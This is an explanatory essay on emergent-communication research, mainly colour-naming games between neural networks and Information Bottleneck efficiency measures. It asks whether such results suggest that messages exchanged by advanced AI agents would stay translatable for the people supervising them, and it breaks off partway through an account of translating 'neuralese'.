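# What naming games imply about translating the communication of advanced AI

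## What is the argument from naming games to translatable AI?

Emergent communication is a branch of AI research that studies how artificial agents learn to signal to one another without being given a language. Researchers train two or more neural networks on a task they can complete only by exchanging messages, then examine the messages. The networks develop their own vocabulary, which people may not be able to understand.

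Colour is the favourite test case because data on human usage are fairly easy to gather and languages divide the same continuous range of colours in noticeably different ways, which gives researchers something to compare the machines with. In 2020 and 2021 two research groups reported that neural networks playing simple colour games develop vocabularies about as efficient as human ones, using a precise definition of efficiency from information theory. People who supervise AI agents will want to read what the agents tell each other. If networks on their own name colours roughly as people do, then perhaps the messages of much more capable agents, trained on real tasks, will also be translatable. This inference takes several steps, which are easier to judge once the details of the game are clear.

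### One round of the game

A good example is the game in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021). Its two players, Speaker and Listener, are neural networks. The colours are the 330 standard chips that fieldworkers for the World Color Survey showed to speakers of 110 languages of non-industrialised societies. Each chip is represented by its three coordinates in CIELAB, a space that colour scientists designed so that the distance between two points roughly matches how different the two colours look to a person.

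A round begins when the program draws a chip at random, say a dull orange, and feeds its coordinates to Speaker. Speaker assigns a probability to each of 1,024 possible words, and the program picks one according to those probabilities. The words are initially meaningless symbols. Facebook AI's post about the work, *AI names colors much as humans do* (2021), uses "blap" as an example. Listener then receives "blap" and two chips, the orange one and a distractor, without being told which is the target, and assigns each a probability of being the target. If the orange chip gets the higher probability, the round succeeds. Training adjusts both networks to make success more likely.

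At first, "blap" is meaningless. The players stop improving after about six million rounds on average, and by then "blap" refers to some region of colour space.

The networks are trained only to succeed at the game. Nothing rewards a small vocabulary, and Speaker has 1,024 words for 330 chips, enough to give every chip its own name. The only constraint is that each message must be a single symbol from a fixed set, so the players communicate through a *discrete channel*. The researchers can also make the game harder or easier by setting how far apart the target and distractor colors must be, since telling two shades of orange apart takes a finer vocabulary than telling orange from blue.

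After training, the researchers show Speaker every chip and sample 25 words for each. The resulting table is the agents' *code*, their mapping from meanings to messages. The same chip can get different words. Speaker might call a chip near the edge of a region "blap" fifteen times and something else the other ten, much as people disagree about whether a cushion is blue or green.

A *naming game* is any repeated game in which agents with no shared words come to agree on names by trying to communicate. The version with the distractor is a *discrimination game*, because the listener has to pick the target out of a set. In a *reconstruction game*, the listener gets only the message and must work out from it which colour the speaker saw. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues, 2020) uses a reconstruction game. A listener choosing between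 two chips needs only enough information to rule one out, but when the listener has to reconstruct the colour, any extra detail can help.

### Where the games came from

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described a signalling game in which a sender sees some state of the world and emits a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and acts on it, and both players gain when the act suits the state. Any signal could stand for any state, but once the players have settled on a pairing that works, neither has a reason to depart from it. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, and Lewis used it to explain how a signal can have a meaning by convention alone.

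Lewis cared more about coordination than about information. In *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023) count 138 uses of "coordination" in his book and 11 of "information". The counts are 7 and 358 in the 2010 book in which the philosopher Brian Skyrms combined Lewis's game with information theory. That change of emphasis influenced the colour experiments, where researchers train the networks on coordination (whether Listener picks the right chip) and then grade the code on information (how much a word reveals about the colour). The two usually go together in a colour game, but they don't have to.

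In *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language* (2005), Luc Steels and Tony Belpaeme simulated populations of agents that built up colour categories and names for them by playing games with one another. Agents learned to categorise the world in "discrimination games" and talked to each other in "language games". The practical aim was to build robots that could use a word like "red" to get another robot to pick out a red object, possibly on a distant planet where nobody could program suitable categories in advance.

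They named three constraints on the categories such agents form. The first is the body, meaning the sensors and the processing behind them. The second is the statistical make-up of the surroundings. They noted that agents meant for Mars would have to train on stimuli from Mars. The third is culture, since a population can settle on one way of dividing things up, as many human communities have settled on a single word for blue and green. Shared bodies and surroundings would push machines towards human categories, but culture could still lead them to form different ones.

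Research on emergent language surged a decade later, between 2016 and 2018, when researchers moved from hand-built simulations to agents that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), according to *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications. The survey lists communication between agents and humans, as well as among agents, as a fundamental goal of the field.

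Meanwhile, linguists were trying to explain why colour vocabularies vary so much between languages, yet only within limits. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued in 1969 that languages add colour terms in a roughly fixed order, starting with dark and light and then red. The World Color Survey supplied data on a larger scale. By 2018 there was a mathematical account of the pattern, which the neural-network researchers used to evaluate their agents.

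### How to measure a code

That account comes from *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018). It is based on the *Information Bottleneck*, a method that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999 for compressing one thing while keeping the information it gives about another. By this standard, a good vocabulary is as informative to the listener as possible for the amount of detail it carries.

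The model has an idealised speaker and an idealised listener. The speaker has a colour chip in mind, but not precisely, so the model represents her meaning, M, as a probability distribution over all the chips, highest at that chip and lower for less similar colours. W is the word she says, and U is the actual colour, which the listener wants to know. A code is a set of probabilities q(w|m), each the probability that she says word w given meaning m. The listener knows the code and interprets each word optimally, by averaging the distributions for all the meanings that could have led to it.

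The analysis also depends on the *need distribution*, p(m), which gives how often each meaning has to be communicated. If people often talk about ripe fruit and rarely about the sky, a vocabulary that distinguishes more finely among reds than among blues serves them well. Zaslavsky and colleagues inferred a need distribution from human naming data and used equal frequencies for all color chips as a baseline. Chaabouni and colleagues used equal frequencies for their main results.

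*Complexity* is the number of bits a code spends on expressing meanings. Formally it is I(M;W), the mutual information between meaning and word, which measures how much knowing the one reduces uncertainty about the other. Some cases make this concrete:

- A speaker who calls every chip "blap" has a code of zero bits, since the word reveals nothing about what she meant.
- Two words with sharp boundaries, each used half the time, cost one bit.
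- A separate word for each of the 330 chips costs log₂ 330, or about 8.4 bits, if all chips come up equally often. Under the need distribution that Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated, the same code costs about 7.4 bits, because some colours come up far more often than others and the word is therefore easier to guess.

Human languages and the networks' codes both fall far below that ceiling. The codes in the 2021 experiments used between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, which Chaabouni and colleagues report is within the human range. A code with seven equally common words and sharp boundaries between them uses 2.8 bits. Blurred boundaries and uneven use lower that number, so a code with three or more words can use less than one bit.

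*Informativeness* is how well a listener can recover the speaker's meaning, whatever the task. (Many papers, including both of the colour papers just mentioned, call it accuracy.) Its formula is I(U;W), the mutual information between the colour and the word. Before hearing anything, the listener has only a vague expectation about the colour, based on how often each one comes up. Hearing "blap" narrows that expectation, and informativeness is the average amount of narrowing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of the gap between the speaker's cloud and the cloud the listener ends up with, and it is zero when the two match. Its average over all conversations is I(M;U) − I(U;W). Since I(M;U) does not depend on the vocabulary, raising informativeness is the same as reducing misunderstanding.

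The Information Bottleneck objective puts the two quantities together. The best code is the one that minimises

I(M;W) − β I(U;W)

where β (beta), a number no smaller than 1, sets how much a bit of informativeness is worth relative to a bit of complexity. Minimising the first term pushes towards fewer and vaguer words. The minus sign means that the second term pushes the other way.

β starts at 1 because at or below that value the best code is one word for everything. The colour affects the word only through the speaker's meaning, so I(U;W) is never larger than I(M;W). If a bit of informativeness is worth no more than a bit of complexity, adding words therefore can't improve the trade-off. As β rises above 1, more distinctions become worthwhile and new categories split off, until at very large β every chip has its own word. Plotting the best code for each β, with complexity on the horizontal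 axis and informativeness on the vertical axis, gives a curve that no code can rise above. An *efficient* code is on or near that curve.

Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the surveyed languages and English all lay near the curve, with an average fitted β of about 1.03. People seem to value being understood only slightly more than keeping the vocabulary simple. The languages also lie on the steepest stretch of the curve, where each additional bit of complexity adds the most understanding.

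The curve doesn't single out human vocabularies, though. A language with one word for everything lies on it, and so does a language with one word per chip, but nobody speaks either. Chaabouni and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't specify where along the curve a language should be. They were struck that their networks ended up both near the curve and in the same short, low-complexity stretch of it as human languages, even though the researchers used the clouds of meaning and the formula above only after training, to evaluate the results.

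### From colour words to advanced AI

With these terms in hand, the case for expecting translatable messages from advanced AI can be set out as four premises:

1. Agents that must communicate arrive at efficient codes.
2. Efficient codes resemble human categories.
3. Where a code resembles human categories, people can translate it.
4. The same pressures act on capable agents with real tasks.

If all four hold, the messages of capable, task-trained agents should stay translatable. No one discussed here argues for the whole chain, so it is best treated as a reconstruction from claims that different people have made for different reasons. Facebook AI came closest. Its post called the colour results exciting for anyone building AI that communicates with people in natural language, because networks trained on a common task can develop systems sharing "core properties of human language". The post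 did not claim that people could read what the networks write.

The claim that communicating agents reach efficient codes has the most direct support. Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that efficient categorisation is "a general property of discrete communication systems". Their networks have no human biology, so a quirk of the human brain cannot explain the result. Kågebäck and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a reconstruction game with different rules and a different training method, so the pattern is unlikely to depend on one particular set-up. But the conclusion covers only discrete communication, not agents that pass each other their internal vectors instead of symbols. When Chaabouni and colleagues let the messages become more continuous, the codes grew more complex and eventually stopped being efficient. Even agents that use symbols do not always develop efficient codes. Tucker,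 Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, count needless complexity among the common faults of invented codes.

For colour, the evidence mostly suggests that efficient codes resemble human ones. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) summarises earlier findings that codes optimal by the Information Bottleneck often correspond closely to the colour systems of real languages. One exception is yellow, which the theory predicts should be among the very first categories to appear, although the simplest vocabularies in the World Color Survey have no dominant yellow term. Other work has applied the framework to the names of household objects and animals, in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019), and to family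 terms, in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025).

Still, much of this work starts from human languages and tests whether they are efficient, whereas the argument about AI depends on the converse, that an efficient code will look human. Efficiency is relative to a space of meanings and a need distribution. The colour studies use a model of human colour vision as the space of meanings, and Zaslavsky and colleagues drew their preferred need distribution from human speech. The networks of 2021 received their colours in that same human-centred space. An agent with different sensors, or different things to talk about, could have a perfectly efficient code for its own meanings and needs that divides the world into categories no human language uses.

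In *Language and the game of life*, a commentary on the 2005 simulations, Harnad (2005) wrote that "color categories are unrepresentative of categories in general", and that language does much more than name things. In his view, language evolved because it let people acquire new categories by instruction instead of slow trial and error. Colour games leave out this kind of learning because both players already see the same chips. Zubek and colleagues make a related complaint about signalling games in general. Natural languages have grammar, tolerate ambiguity and allow talk about abstractions, and a table that pairs signals with objects captures none of this. They think the field is stuck in a "local minimum", where small improvements to existing models no longer produce better ones. Peters and colleagues likewise caution that encouraging agents to communicate will not by itself produce a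 language with the characteristics of a natural one.

The step from similar categories to translation has had less scrutiny, perhaps because it sounds obvious. Steels and Belpaeme wrote that if machines could arrive at categories similar to those of humans, communication between the two would become "more feasible", though they conceded that the agents might end up with a quite different repertoire. They claimed only that similar categories would help translation, not that translation requires them. English speakers, for example, can describe in a phrase many things for which English has no single word.

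The remaining claim is that capable agents with real tasks face the same pressures as the players of colour games. Chaabouni and colleagues lean towards this claim, suggesting that efficient and fairly simple categories "might generally arise" in systems that exchange discrete messages about their world. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) instead proposed, in a short workshop paper called *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, that engineers could use the principle to give machines human-like representations. If engineers have to build the pressure in, we can't count on it arising without them.

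A colour game is very different from a real job. The 2021 Speaker network had three hidden layers of 1,000 units each and only 330 colour chips to communicate about. Both players also won or lost together, unlike agents in a negotiation.

Tucker and colleagues give the most precise reason for doubting that the pressures carry over. They separate informativeness from *utility*, which is success at one particular task. Suppose a passenger has only two words to guide an inattentive driver along a straight road. The most useful pair means "straight" and "veering". The most informative pair splits the circle of possible steering angles in half, which gives a better idea of the wheel's position in general but helps much less in staying on the road. The narrower the range of acceptable angles, the more the two codes differ. An agent rewarded only for doing its job is pushed towards the useful pair,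 whereas the efficiency measured in the colour studies concerns informativeness. But both pairs are easy to explain in English, so a code can fall well short of the Information Bottleneck's ideal and still be translatable.

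## How closely did the colour experiments match human naming?

The networks' colour-naming systems were consistently efficient, but their resemblance to human vocabularies varied more and depended heavily on what the researchers added to the training beyond the game itself. Efficiency and resemblance have to be tested separately because a naming system can lie close to the Information Bottleneck curve and still group colours in a way that no human language does.

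### Sixty successful pairs

Chaabouni and colleagues set a minimum distance between target and distractor by ranking all pairs of the 330 chips from most similar to most different and choosing a percentile of that ranking. At the 50th percentile, for example, the target and distractor had to be at least as far apart as the median pair of chips. They tried seven settings, from the 20th percentile to the 80th. Below that range the players failed to settle on a working vocabulary, and above it the palette had too few colours distant enough to serve as distractors.

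The researchers trained 20 pairs of networks from different random starting points at each of seven settings, 140 pairs in total. They analysed only the 60 pairs that reached a success rate of at least 95%. The findings therefore describe pairs that learned to communicate well, which is a reasonable group to study but fewer than half of those trained.

The researchers compared the networks with 108 of the 110 languages in the World Color Survey, leaving out two with very sparse data, and with an estimate for English. The networks' codes, at 0.84 to 2.8 bits, fell short of the theoretical curve by amounts within the human range. Both the human and network codes corresponded to the stretch of the curve where β is between 1 and 1.14.

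Harder games produced more complex codes, but the increase was gradual. The trend across all seven settings was statistically significant, although no two settings differed significantly from each other. Neither the surveyed languages nor the networks had a two-word code. Even when the researchers changed the game so that two words were enough for perfect play, the networks still ended up with at least three, and the researchers could not explain why.

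Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether the codes stayed simple because the game required nothing finer. They built artificial vocabularies with a standard clustering algorithm, which groups similar colours together, and used the cluster labels as words. They then increased the number of clusters to find how many bits such a vocabulary needed for an ideal listener to make no mistakes. The table compares the simplest error-free vocabulary at each setting with the most successful pair of networks.

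| Minimum distance (percentile) | Bits used by best network pair | Rounds that pair got wrong | Bits for flawless play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.50 | 4.55% | 5.39 |
| 30 | 2.28 | 3.03% | 4.34 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 4.24% | 4.01 |
| 50 | 2.68 | 1.21% | 3.75 |
| 60 | 2.17 | 3.03% | 3.44 |
| 70 | 2.30 | 2.44% | 3.39 |
| 80 | 2.24 | 1.22% | 3.12 |

In the hardest game, flawless play required 5.39 bits, equivalent to about 42 equally common words with sharp boundaries. The best pair used the equivalent of fewer than six. This was usually enough because the program draws the distractor at random from all the colours beyond the minimum distance, so most rounds are much easier than a round at that minimum. A coarse vocabulary fails only in the occasional round where the two colours are close.

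The networks therefore stayed in the human range partly because they made a few mistakes. Every figure in the column for flawless play is higher than the complexity of any of the networks' codes, though a better method than clustering might achieve flawless play with somewhat fewer bits. An error in one round out of thirty is acceptable in colour naming but not in some other jobs, and agents whose reward depended on the rare difficult cases would have a reason to develop finer distinctions than these networks did.

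### What kept the codes simple

Chaabouni and colleagues suspected that the discrete channel was responsible, and they tested this by making it less discrete. Neural networks usually learn by passing small corrections backwards through every calculation that led to an answer. A discrete choice of one word out of 1,024 blocks the corrections from passing from Listener to Speaker, and researchers have two common ways around this.

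The first, called REINFORCE, has Speaker choose a single word, then makes that choice more or less likely in future depending on how the round went. The second, called Gumbel-Softmax, sends Listener a blend of words during training, perhaps mostly "blap" with traces of several others, and single words afterwards. As a setting called the temperature rises, the weight in the blend spreads from almost entirely one word to many, and the message works more like a list of continuous quantities. The 60 pairs described above trained with a temperature of 1, so even their messages were slightly blended during training.

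With the minimum distance fixed at the 50th percentile, the researchers compared REINFORCE with Gumbel-Softmax at temperatures of 1, 5 and 10. The REINFORCE agents, which trained with single words throughout, had the simplest codes, even though their training included a bonus for varied word choice that should have increased complexity. With Gumbel-Softmax, complexity rose with the temperature, and at 10 the codes were also clearly less efficient, meaning that they used more bits than they needed for the understanding they achieved.

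Strictly discrete training was also harder. The researchers launched 180 runs with REINFORCE, compared with 60 for each temperature, because so many of them failed. They attribute the failures to the same pressure towards simplicity that produced the tidy codes. On this account, agents send less information when the channel makes it harder to send, and some pairs send too little to play the game.

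This matters for AI agents because engineers can choose their communication channel. Agents that exchange internal vectors over a *latent channel* would lack the constraint that kept the colour codes efficient. The experiment did not test a fully latent channel, since even the agents trained at a temperature of 10 used single words when tested. But complexity rose steadily as the channel softened, and nothing in the results suggests that the trend would reverse without words.

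Chaabouni and colleagues also varied the size of the networks. With a discrete channel, larger Speakers produced simpler codes, contrary to the natural worry that more powerful agents will develop more elaborate ones. With a softer channel, Speaker size made no significant difference, and Listener size made none with either channel. They suggest that a more capable Speaker uses its extra computing power to find a way to send even fewer bits while keeping the success rate reasonable.

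That is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to read the messages of advanced AI, but all the Speakers, large and small, had the same 330 colours to describe, so extra capacity could only go into compressing them better. A more capable agent in the world would presumably also notice more things. A simpler code is also not necessarily more familiar, since a four-word vocabulary whose categories cut across all of ours would have low complexity too.

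### A different game with similar efficiency

Independent support for the efficiency result comes from Kågebäck and colleagues, whose Listener had to reconstruct the colour from the word alone. Their networks were tiny, with a single hidden layer of 20 units, and had up to 50 words available. Listener guessed one of the 330 chips, and the reward depended on how close the guess was:

reward = exp(−0.001 × d²)

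where d is the distance between the two colours in CIELAB. A perfect guess earns 1. A guess 20 units away earns about 0.67, and one 50 units away earns only about 0.08. Near misses are therefore worth something, whereas in the discrimination game Listener is simply right or wrong.

The researchers also added random noise to the colours and the messages. The colour noise made Speaker's view of each chip unreliable. They trained 25 pairs of agents at each of ten levels of colour noise, for 250 pairs in all. The agents used fewer words as this noise increased, so the size of the vocabulary came from the environment rather than a limit set in advance. The message noise was small and constant.

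The noise on the messages helps to reconcile this experiment with the one from 2021. Most of Kågebäck's agents sent continuous messages during training, which, going by the temperature results, should have led to complicated and inefficient codes. But noise garbles fine gradations, so the agents learned to put almost all the weight of each message on a single word. When the researchers trained some pairs with strictly discrete messages instead, their vocabularies resembled human ones to about the same degree. It seems that a noisy channel can partly substitute for a discrete one, at least in a game this small.

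The researchers compared artificial and human vocabularies with the same number of words, measuring how much information about a colour is lost when a word stands for it. The agents' vocabularies lost about as much as human ones did. Both lost much less than random divisions of the colours and somewhat more than a near-ideal division computed by a clustering algorithm.

These results agree with those of Chaabouni's group, but Kågebäck's group also tested whether the agents' categories were in the same places as human ones, and found a much weaker match. They used the adjusted Rand index, which measures how far two vocabularies agree on which pairs of chips share a word. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Agents and human languages with the same number of words had an average index between 0.17 and 0.32, compared with 0.45 to 0.72 among human languages. The highest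 human figures, for three and ten words, come from only four and two languages respectively.

The clustering algorithm had no speaker, listener or reward, and grouped the chips by their distances in CIELAB. Its groupings had an index between 0.27 and 0.42 and were closer to human vocabularies than the agents' groupings at every size from three words to eleven. Playing the game was therefore not needed to match human vocabularies as closely as the agents did.

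Human languages with few colour words separate light from dark, but the agents with few words did not. The researchers suggest that the noise may be the cause, because they applied it equally to every dimension of colour and the chips vary least in lightness. New colour words also did not appear in the order that Berlin and Kay found in human languages.

### Efficient vocabularies that nobody speaks

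In a supplement to their paper, Chaabouni and colleagues also compared the networks' categories directly with those of human languages. They found important commonalities, especially in the shape of the regions, but acknowledged that the networks' categories "depart to some extent from those typically defined by human color naming". In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Emil Carlsson, Devdatt Dubhashi and Terry Regier set out to explain how a code could be so efficient and still depart from human usage.

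They first generated 800 vocabularies at random, without any agents, making 100 of each size from three to ten words. For each word they picked a chip as its centre, and the probability of using the word for a given chip fell off smoothly with distance from that centre. They kept all the vocabularies within the range of complexity found in the World Color Survey.

To measure resemblance, they used the *generalized Normalized Information Distance* (gNID), which Zaslavsky and colleagues introduced in 2018. Roughly, it reflects how well you could predict one vocabulary's word for a chip from the other's. Identical systems have a gNID of zero, and higher values mean less similar systems. Unlike the adjusted Rand index, gNID accounts for fuzzy boundaries, where speakers use different words for the same chip.

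The random vocabularies were more efficient than the human languages, and 38% of them were unlike any surveyed language, with a gNID of more than 0.29 from the nearest one. These unfamiliar vocabularies were also more efficient than the human languages and, if anything, slightly more efficient than the random vocabularies that resembled human ones.

The exact percentage depends on the gNID threshold. Carlsson and colleagues chose 0.29 by picking three human languages, matching each with a random vocabulary clearly unlike it, and taking the smallest gNID they found between the two groups. The main point doesn't depend on this choice. The Information Bottleneck problem can have several optimal or nearly optimal solutions, so there are many efficient ways to divide up the colours, and people use only some of them.

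Efficiency may still matter to human naming. *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) compared each surveyed language with 39 altered copies of itself. Each copy shifted all the category boundaries by the same amount around the circle of hues, which kept the categories' sizes and shapes on the colour chart but moved them to different colours. Efficiency was good at distinguishing the real languages from the shifted ones, so the boundaries in real languages do seem to be well placed. The random vocabularies of Carlsson and colleagues pose a harder test, because their categories can be arranged in any way, not only as shifted versions of human ones.

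Convex categories are weak evidence that a network names colours as people do. A category is *convex* if, whenever two colours belong to it, every colour between them does too. Human colour categories are mostly convex, and so were those of Chaabouni's networks, which her group reported as one of the commonalities. But Imel and Zaslavsky found that the shifted copies of human languages were highly convex as well. They also generated 971,525 perfectly convex colour vocabularies and found that many were highly inefficient and looked nothing like human naming.

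### Teaching the next generation

If efficiency leaves so many possibilities open, something else must have steered human languages towards the ones they use. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that it is the need to teach the language to newcomers. They tested this with a procedure called neural iterated learning, in which successive generations of agents learn a vocabulary from their predecessors. Each generation goes through the following steps:

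1. A new Speaker, with no knowledge of colour words, learns from 300 examples of colours that the previous Speaker named. The examples can include repeats, so the new Speaker never sees names for all 330 chips and has to guess the rest.
2. A new Listener learns by playing the reconstruction game with this Speaker, which doesn't change in the meantime.
3. The two play together and both adapt.
4. Speaker names a fresh sample of colours, which becomes the lesson for the next generation.

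The process stops after 250 generations, or earlier if the vocabulary is no longer changing much. Learning from incomplete examples favours vocabularies that are simple enough to guess, and playing the game favours those that are informative enough to be useful.

The researchers ran the process on the 302 random vocabularies that had been unlike any human language. On average, the gNID from each vocabulary to the nearest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, while efficiency improved slightly. When the process started from scratch, the results were again closer to human languages than the random vocabularies were. It also matched languages with three colour words better than the Information Bottleneck theory did, since the theory's optimal three-word vocabulary differs noticeably from what people use. Most of the three-word vocabularies it produced resembled human ones, and a smaller group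 resembled the theoretical optimum. However, about 7% of the four-word vocabularies had separate words for blue and green but no clear word for dark, a combination that does not occur in the survey.

Carlsson and colleagues then removed the game and the teaching one at a time. With teaching alone, the vocabularies became too simple, and about 6% of them collapsed into one word for everything. With the game alone, many vocabularies became far more complex than any in the survey. With both, complexity stayed within the human range even when the agents had 100 words available. Because this comparison uses complexity rather than gNID, it shows that teaching kept complexity within the human range but is only indirect evidence that teaching also moved the category boundaries.

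The result for the game without teaching also complicates the 2021 findings. Those agents sent single discrete words and still went well beyond the human range, while Chaabouni's networks stayed inside it. One likely reason is that a more precise word always earns a little more in the reconstruction game, whereas in the discrimination game extra precision rarely changes which of two chips Listener picks. A discrete channel pushes agents to send less information, but how much they send depends on what the task rewards.

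An AI agent that learns a task with one partner and never has to teach its code to a newcomer is like the agents without teaching in the colour experiments. Developers could add a teaching step, but the task does not include one.

### Training for the task alone

The most direct comparison for the purposes of task-trained AI comes from Tucker and colleagues, who varied the training objective itself. Their colour game was again a discrimination game. Speaker saw a slightly noisy version of the target and sent a message. Listener first tried to reconstruct from the message what Speaker had seen, and then used the reconstruction to choose between the target and a distractor. This design lets the researchers reward the two achievements separately. The objective is to maximise

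λ_U × utility − λ_I × reconstruction error − λ_C × complexity

where each λ (lambda) is a weight that the researchers choose. Utility here means picking the right chip, and a smaller reconstruction error means a more informative message.

The researchers gave utility and informativeness equal weight and trained the agents until they played well. Then they gradually raised the penalty on complexity over another 50 rounds of training. Neighbouring categories merged and the vocabulary shrank, producing a series of codes from complex to simple. Some of the complex codes looked like the colour vocabulary of Chiquitano and some of the simple ones like that of Ifugao, both languages in the survey.

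For comparison, the researchers trained two other kinds of agents on utility alone, with no reward for informativeness and no penalty for complexity. They then took each human language in the survey, found the artificial code nearest to it, and averaged the distances:

- Agents trained on utility alone had an average gNID of 0.42 or 0.38, depending on the form of their messages.
- Agents trained on all three terms had an average gNID of 0.151.
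- The theoretically optimal codes of the Information Bottleneck had an average gNID of 0.18.

The agents trained only to succeed at the task (utility alone) came fairly close to the theoretical limit of efficiency, but their naming was far from human naming. Their average deviations from the limit were 0.06 and 0.08, against 0.024 for the agents trained on all three terms. Carlsson and colleagues describe vocabularies with typical deviations of 0.07 to 0.09 as highly efficient, on what appears to be a very similar scale.

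The agents that scored best also used a new kind of message, in which words are points in a continuous space and similar colours tend to get nearby words. This format seems unlikely to explain the improvement, because agents with ordinary separate symbols did about as well when the researchers trained them on a comparable three-part objective. The way the average is calculated is a more serious problem. It takes each human language and finds the closest match among the artificial codes. Agents that pass through a long series of codes offer many candidates, while the researchers could get variety from the agents trained on utility alone only by giving them vocabularies of different sizes. Some of the gap between 0.15 and 0.4 may therefore come from having more codes to choose from. Because the average starts from the human languages, the figure of 0.151 doesn't guarantee that every code in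 the series looks human. It also can't be compared with the 0.25 in the teaching experiment, where Carlsson and colleagues started from the artificial codes and looked for the nearest language.

Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022) reported an earlier version of the experiment in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*. They had to raise the complexity penalty gradually to get codes similar to each of the human languages. Rewarding informativeness helped the agents learn to communicate faster.

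This comparison matters because developers who train agents to do a job normally reward them for doing it, and that is the condition in which the codes were least like human ones. This happened even though the game required a fairly good general description of colour, since agents had to tell any colour from any other. Most jobs require a narrower understanding of their subject.

Developers might still add the other two terms for their own reasons. An informativeness reward could well become routine because it speeds up learning. The complexity penalty is harder to justify commercially. In a simple navigation task that the 2022 paper also covers, agents under a heavier penalty used simpler messages and performed worse. A developer who cares about performance would keep the penalty small unless they also wanted to be able to understand the messages.

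### What the colour space contributed

All of these experiments gave the agents colours in CIELAB coordinates, so the inputs already reflected which colours look alike to humans. The reconstruction games of Kågebäck's and Carlsson's groups used distances in the same space to reward near misses, and the efficiency measure used them too. Tucker and colleagues also took the frequency of each colour from earlier work on human colour naming.

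It is hard to say how much of the resemblance this explains, because none of these experiments replaced CIELAB with, for example, raw camera readings. CIELAB already reflects part of how human eyes and brains process colour. The clustering result suggests that this explains a good deal of the resemblance, since an algorithm that used only distances in CIELAB matched human vocabularies better than Kågebäck's agents did.

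The experiments are good evidence for the premise that agents who must communicate arrive at efficient codes, as long as the agents cooperate, succeed at the game, and use a channel that is discrete or noisy enough to make information hard to convey. Changing the game, the networks and the training method did not overturn it. The strongest evidence against it comes from making the channel less discrete.

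The experiments give weaker support to the premise that efficient codes resemble human categories. Colour codes came close to human ones when researchers penalised complexity and rewarded informativeness, or when agents had to teach their words to successors. In every case, the agents started with human colour distances. Without those additions, efficient codes could be quite unlike any language in the survey.

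A high gNID shows only that a code divides up the colours differently from people's own vocabulary, not that people would be unable to understand it.

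## What makes a machine's code translatable into human language?

Two languages can be translated into each other even if their words don't match. English has eleven basic colour terms, while a few languages in the World Color Survey have three, roughly one for dark and cool colours, one for light colours and one for reds and other warm colours. No English word matches the dark-and-cool term, but an English speaker can explain it as "black, blue or green". A speaker of the three-term language can convey "green" with something like "dark, as fresh leaves are". These phrases are longer than the words they replace, but they give the listener about the right idea.

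Even when two languages have matching categories, translating between them requires evidence about which sign goes with which thing. We lack that evidence for Linear A, a script of Bronze Age Crete that nobody has deciphered. The people who wrote it had eyes and hands like ours and kept records of ordinary goods, so they presumably had words for many of the things we have words for.

A code is *translatable* if someone could put its messages into human language, using a phrase where no single word will do, so that a human listener would form about the same belief as the intended listener. A code can be translatable even if its categories are very different from ours, as a small example shows.

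### A scale of eight steps

Suppose a gauge has eight steps, all equally likely. People call steps 1–4 "low" and steps 5–8 "high". A machine also has two words, "zop" for steps 3–6 and another for steps 1, 2, 7 and 8.

A listener who knows the machine's code and hears "zop" assigns a probability of ¼ to each of steps 3, 4, 5 and 6. If a translator renders "zop" as "low", the human listener instead assigns ¼ to each of steps 1, 2, 3 and 4. The *total variation distance*, a standard measure of the gap between two such beliefs, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability at every step. It is 0 for identical beliefs and 1 for beliefs with no overlap. Here the listeners differ by ¼ at steps 1, 2, 5 and 6, so the distance is ½ × (¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼) = 0.5. The human listener has put half of the probability on steps 1 and 2, which "zop" rules out.

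"High" does no better than "low", and neither word is better than silence. A person who hears nothing assigns a probability of ⅛ to every step, and that belief is also 0.5 away from the right one. But the phrase "upper half of low or lower half of high" picks out steps 3 to 6 exactly, which reduces the distance to zero.

The translation between these two vocabularies is perfect, even though their gNID, the measure of difference used in the colour experiments, is 1, the highest possible value. Each vocabulary uses one bit, but knowing that the machine said "zop" gives no clue about whether a person would have said "low" or "high".

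The phrase works because people can tell the eight steps apart, even though they have no word for each one. If the gauge showed people only "low" or "high", the phrase would be grammatical but useless. It is also short, because "zop" covers an unbroken stretch of the scale. A machine word for steps 1, 4 and 6 would need a list. For the 330 colour chips, describing a category with no pattern could take 330 yes-or-no answers, one for each chip. Convexity is only weak evidence that a code resembles human ones, but it is more useful for translation, because a person can describe an unbroken region by saying roughly where its edges are.

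### Matching messages by belief

We could translate "zop" because we knew what it covered. With an invented code, somebody has to find that out. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposed a way to do this by comparing beliefs. The agents played cooperative games in which they sent each other lists of 64 numbers, a language called "neuralese". Nobody speaks both neuralese and English, but people had played the same games in English, so both kinds of message were about the same situations.

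In each round, the speaker sees something, x_a, and sends a message, z. The listener sees something else, x_b, and has to work out what the speaker saw. The listener's belief is

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

which is the probability of each thing the speaker might have seen, given the message and the listener's own view. Bayes' rule gives this belief if you know how likely the speaker is to send the message in each situation. For the agents, the researchers estimated these likelihoods from the trained networks. For people, they fitted a model to what human players had written.

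A message z and its proposed translation z′ mean the same thing if they lead to the same belief. The quality of the translation is therefore

q(z, z′) = E[ D_KL( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ) ]

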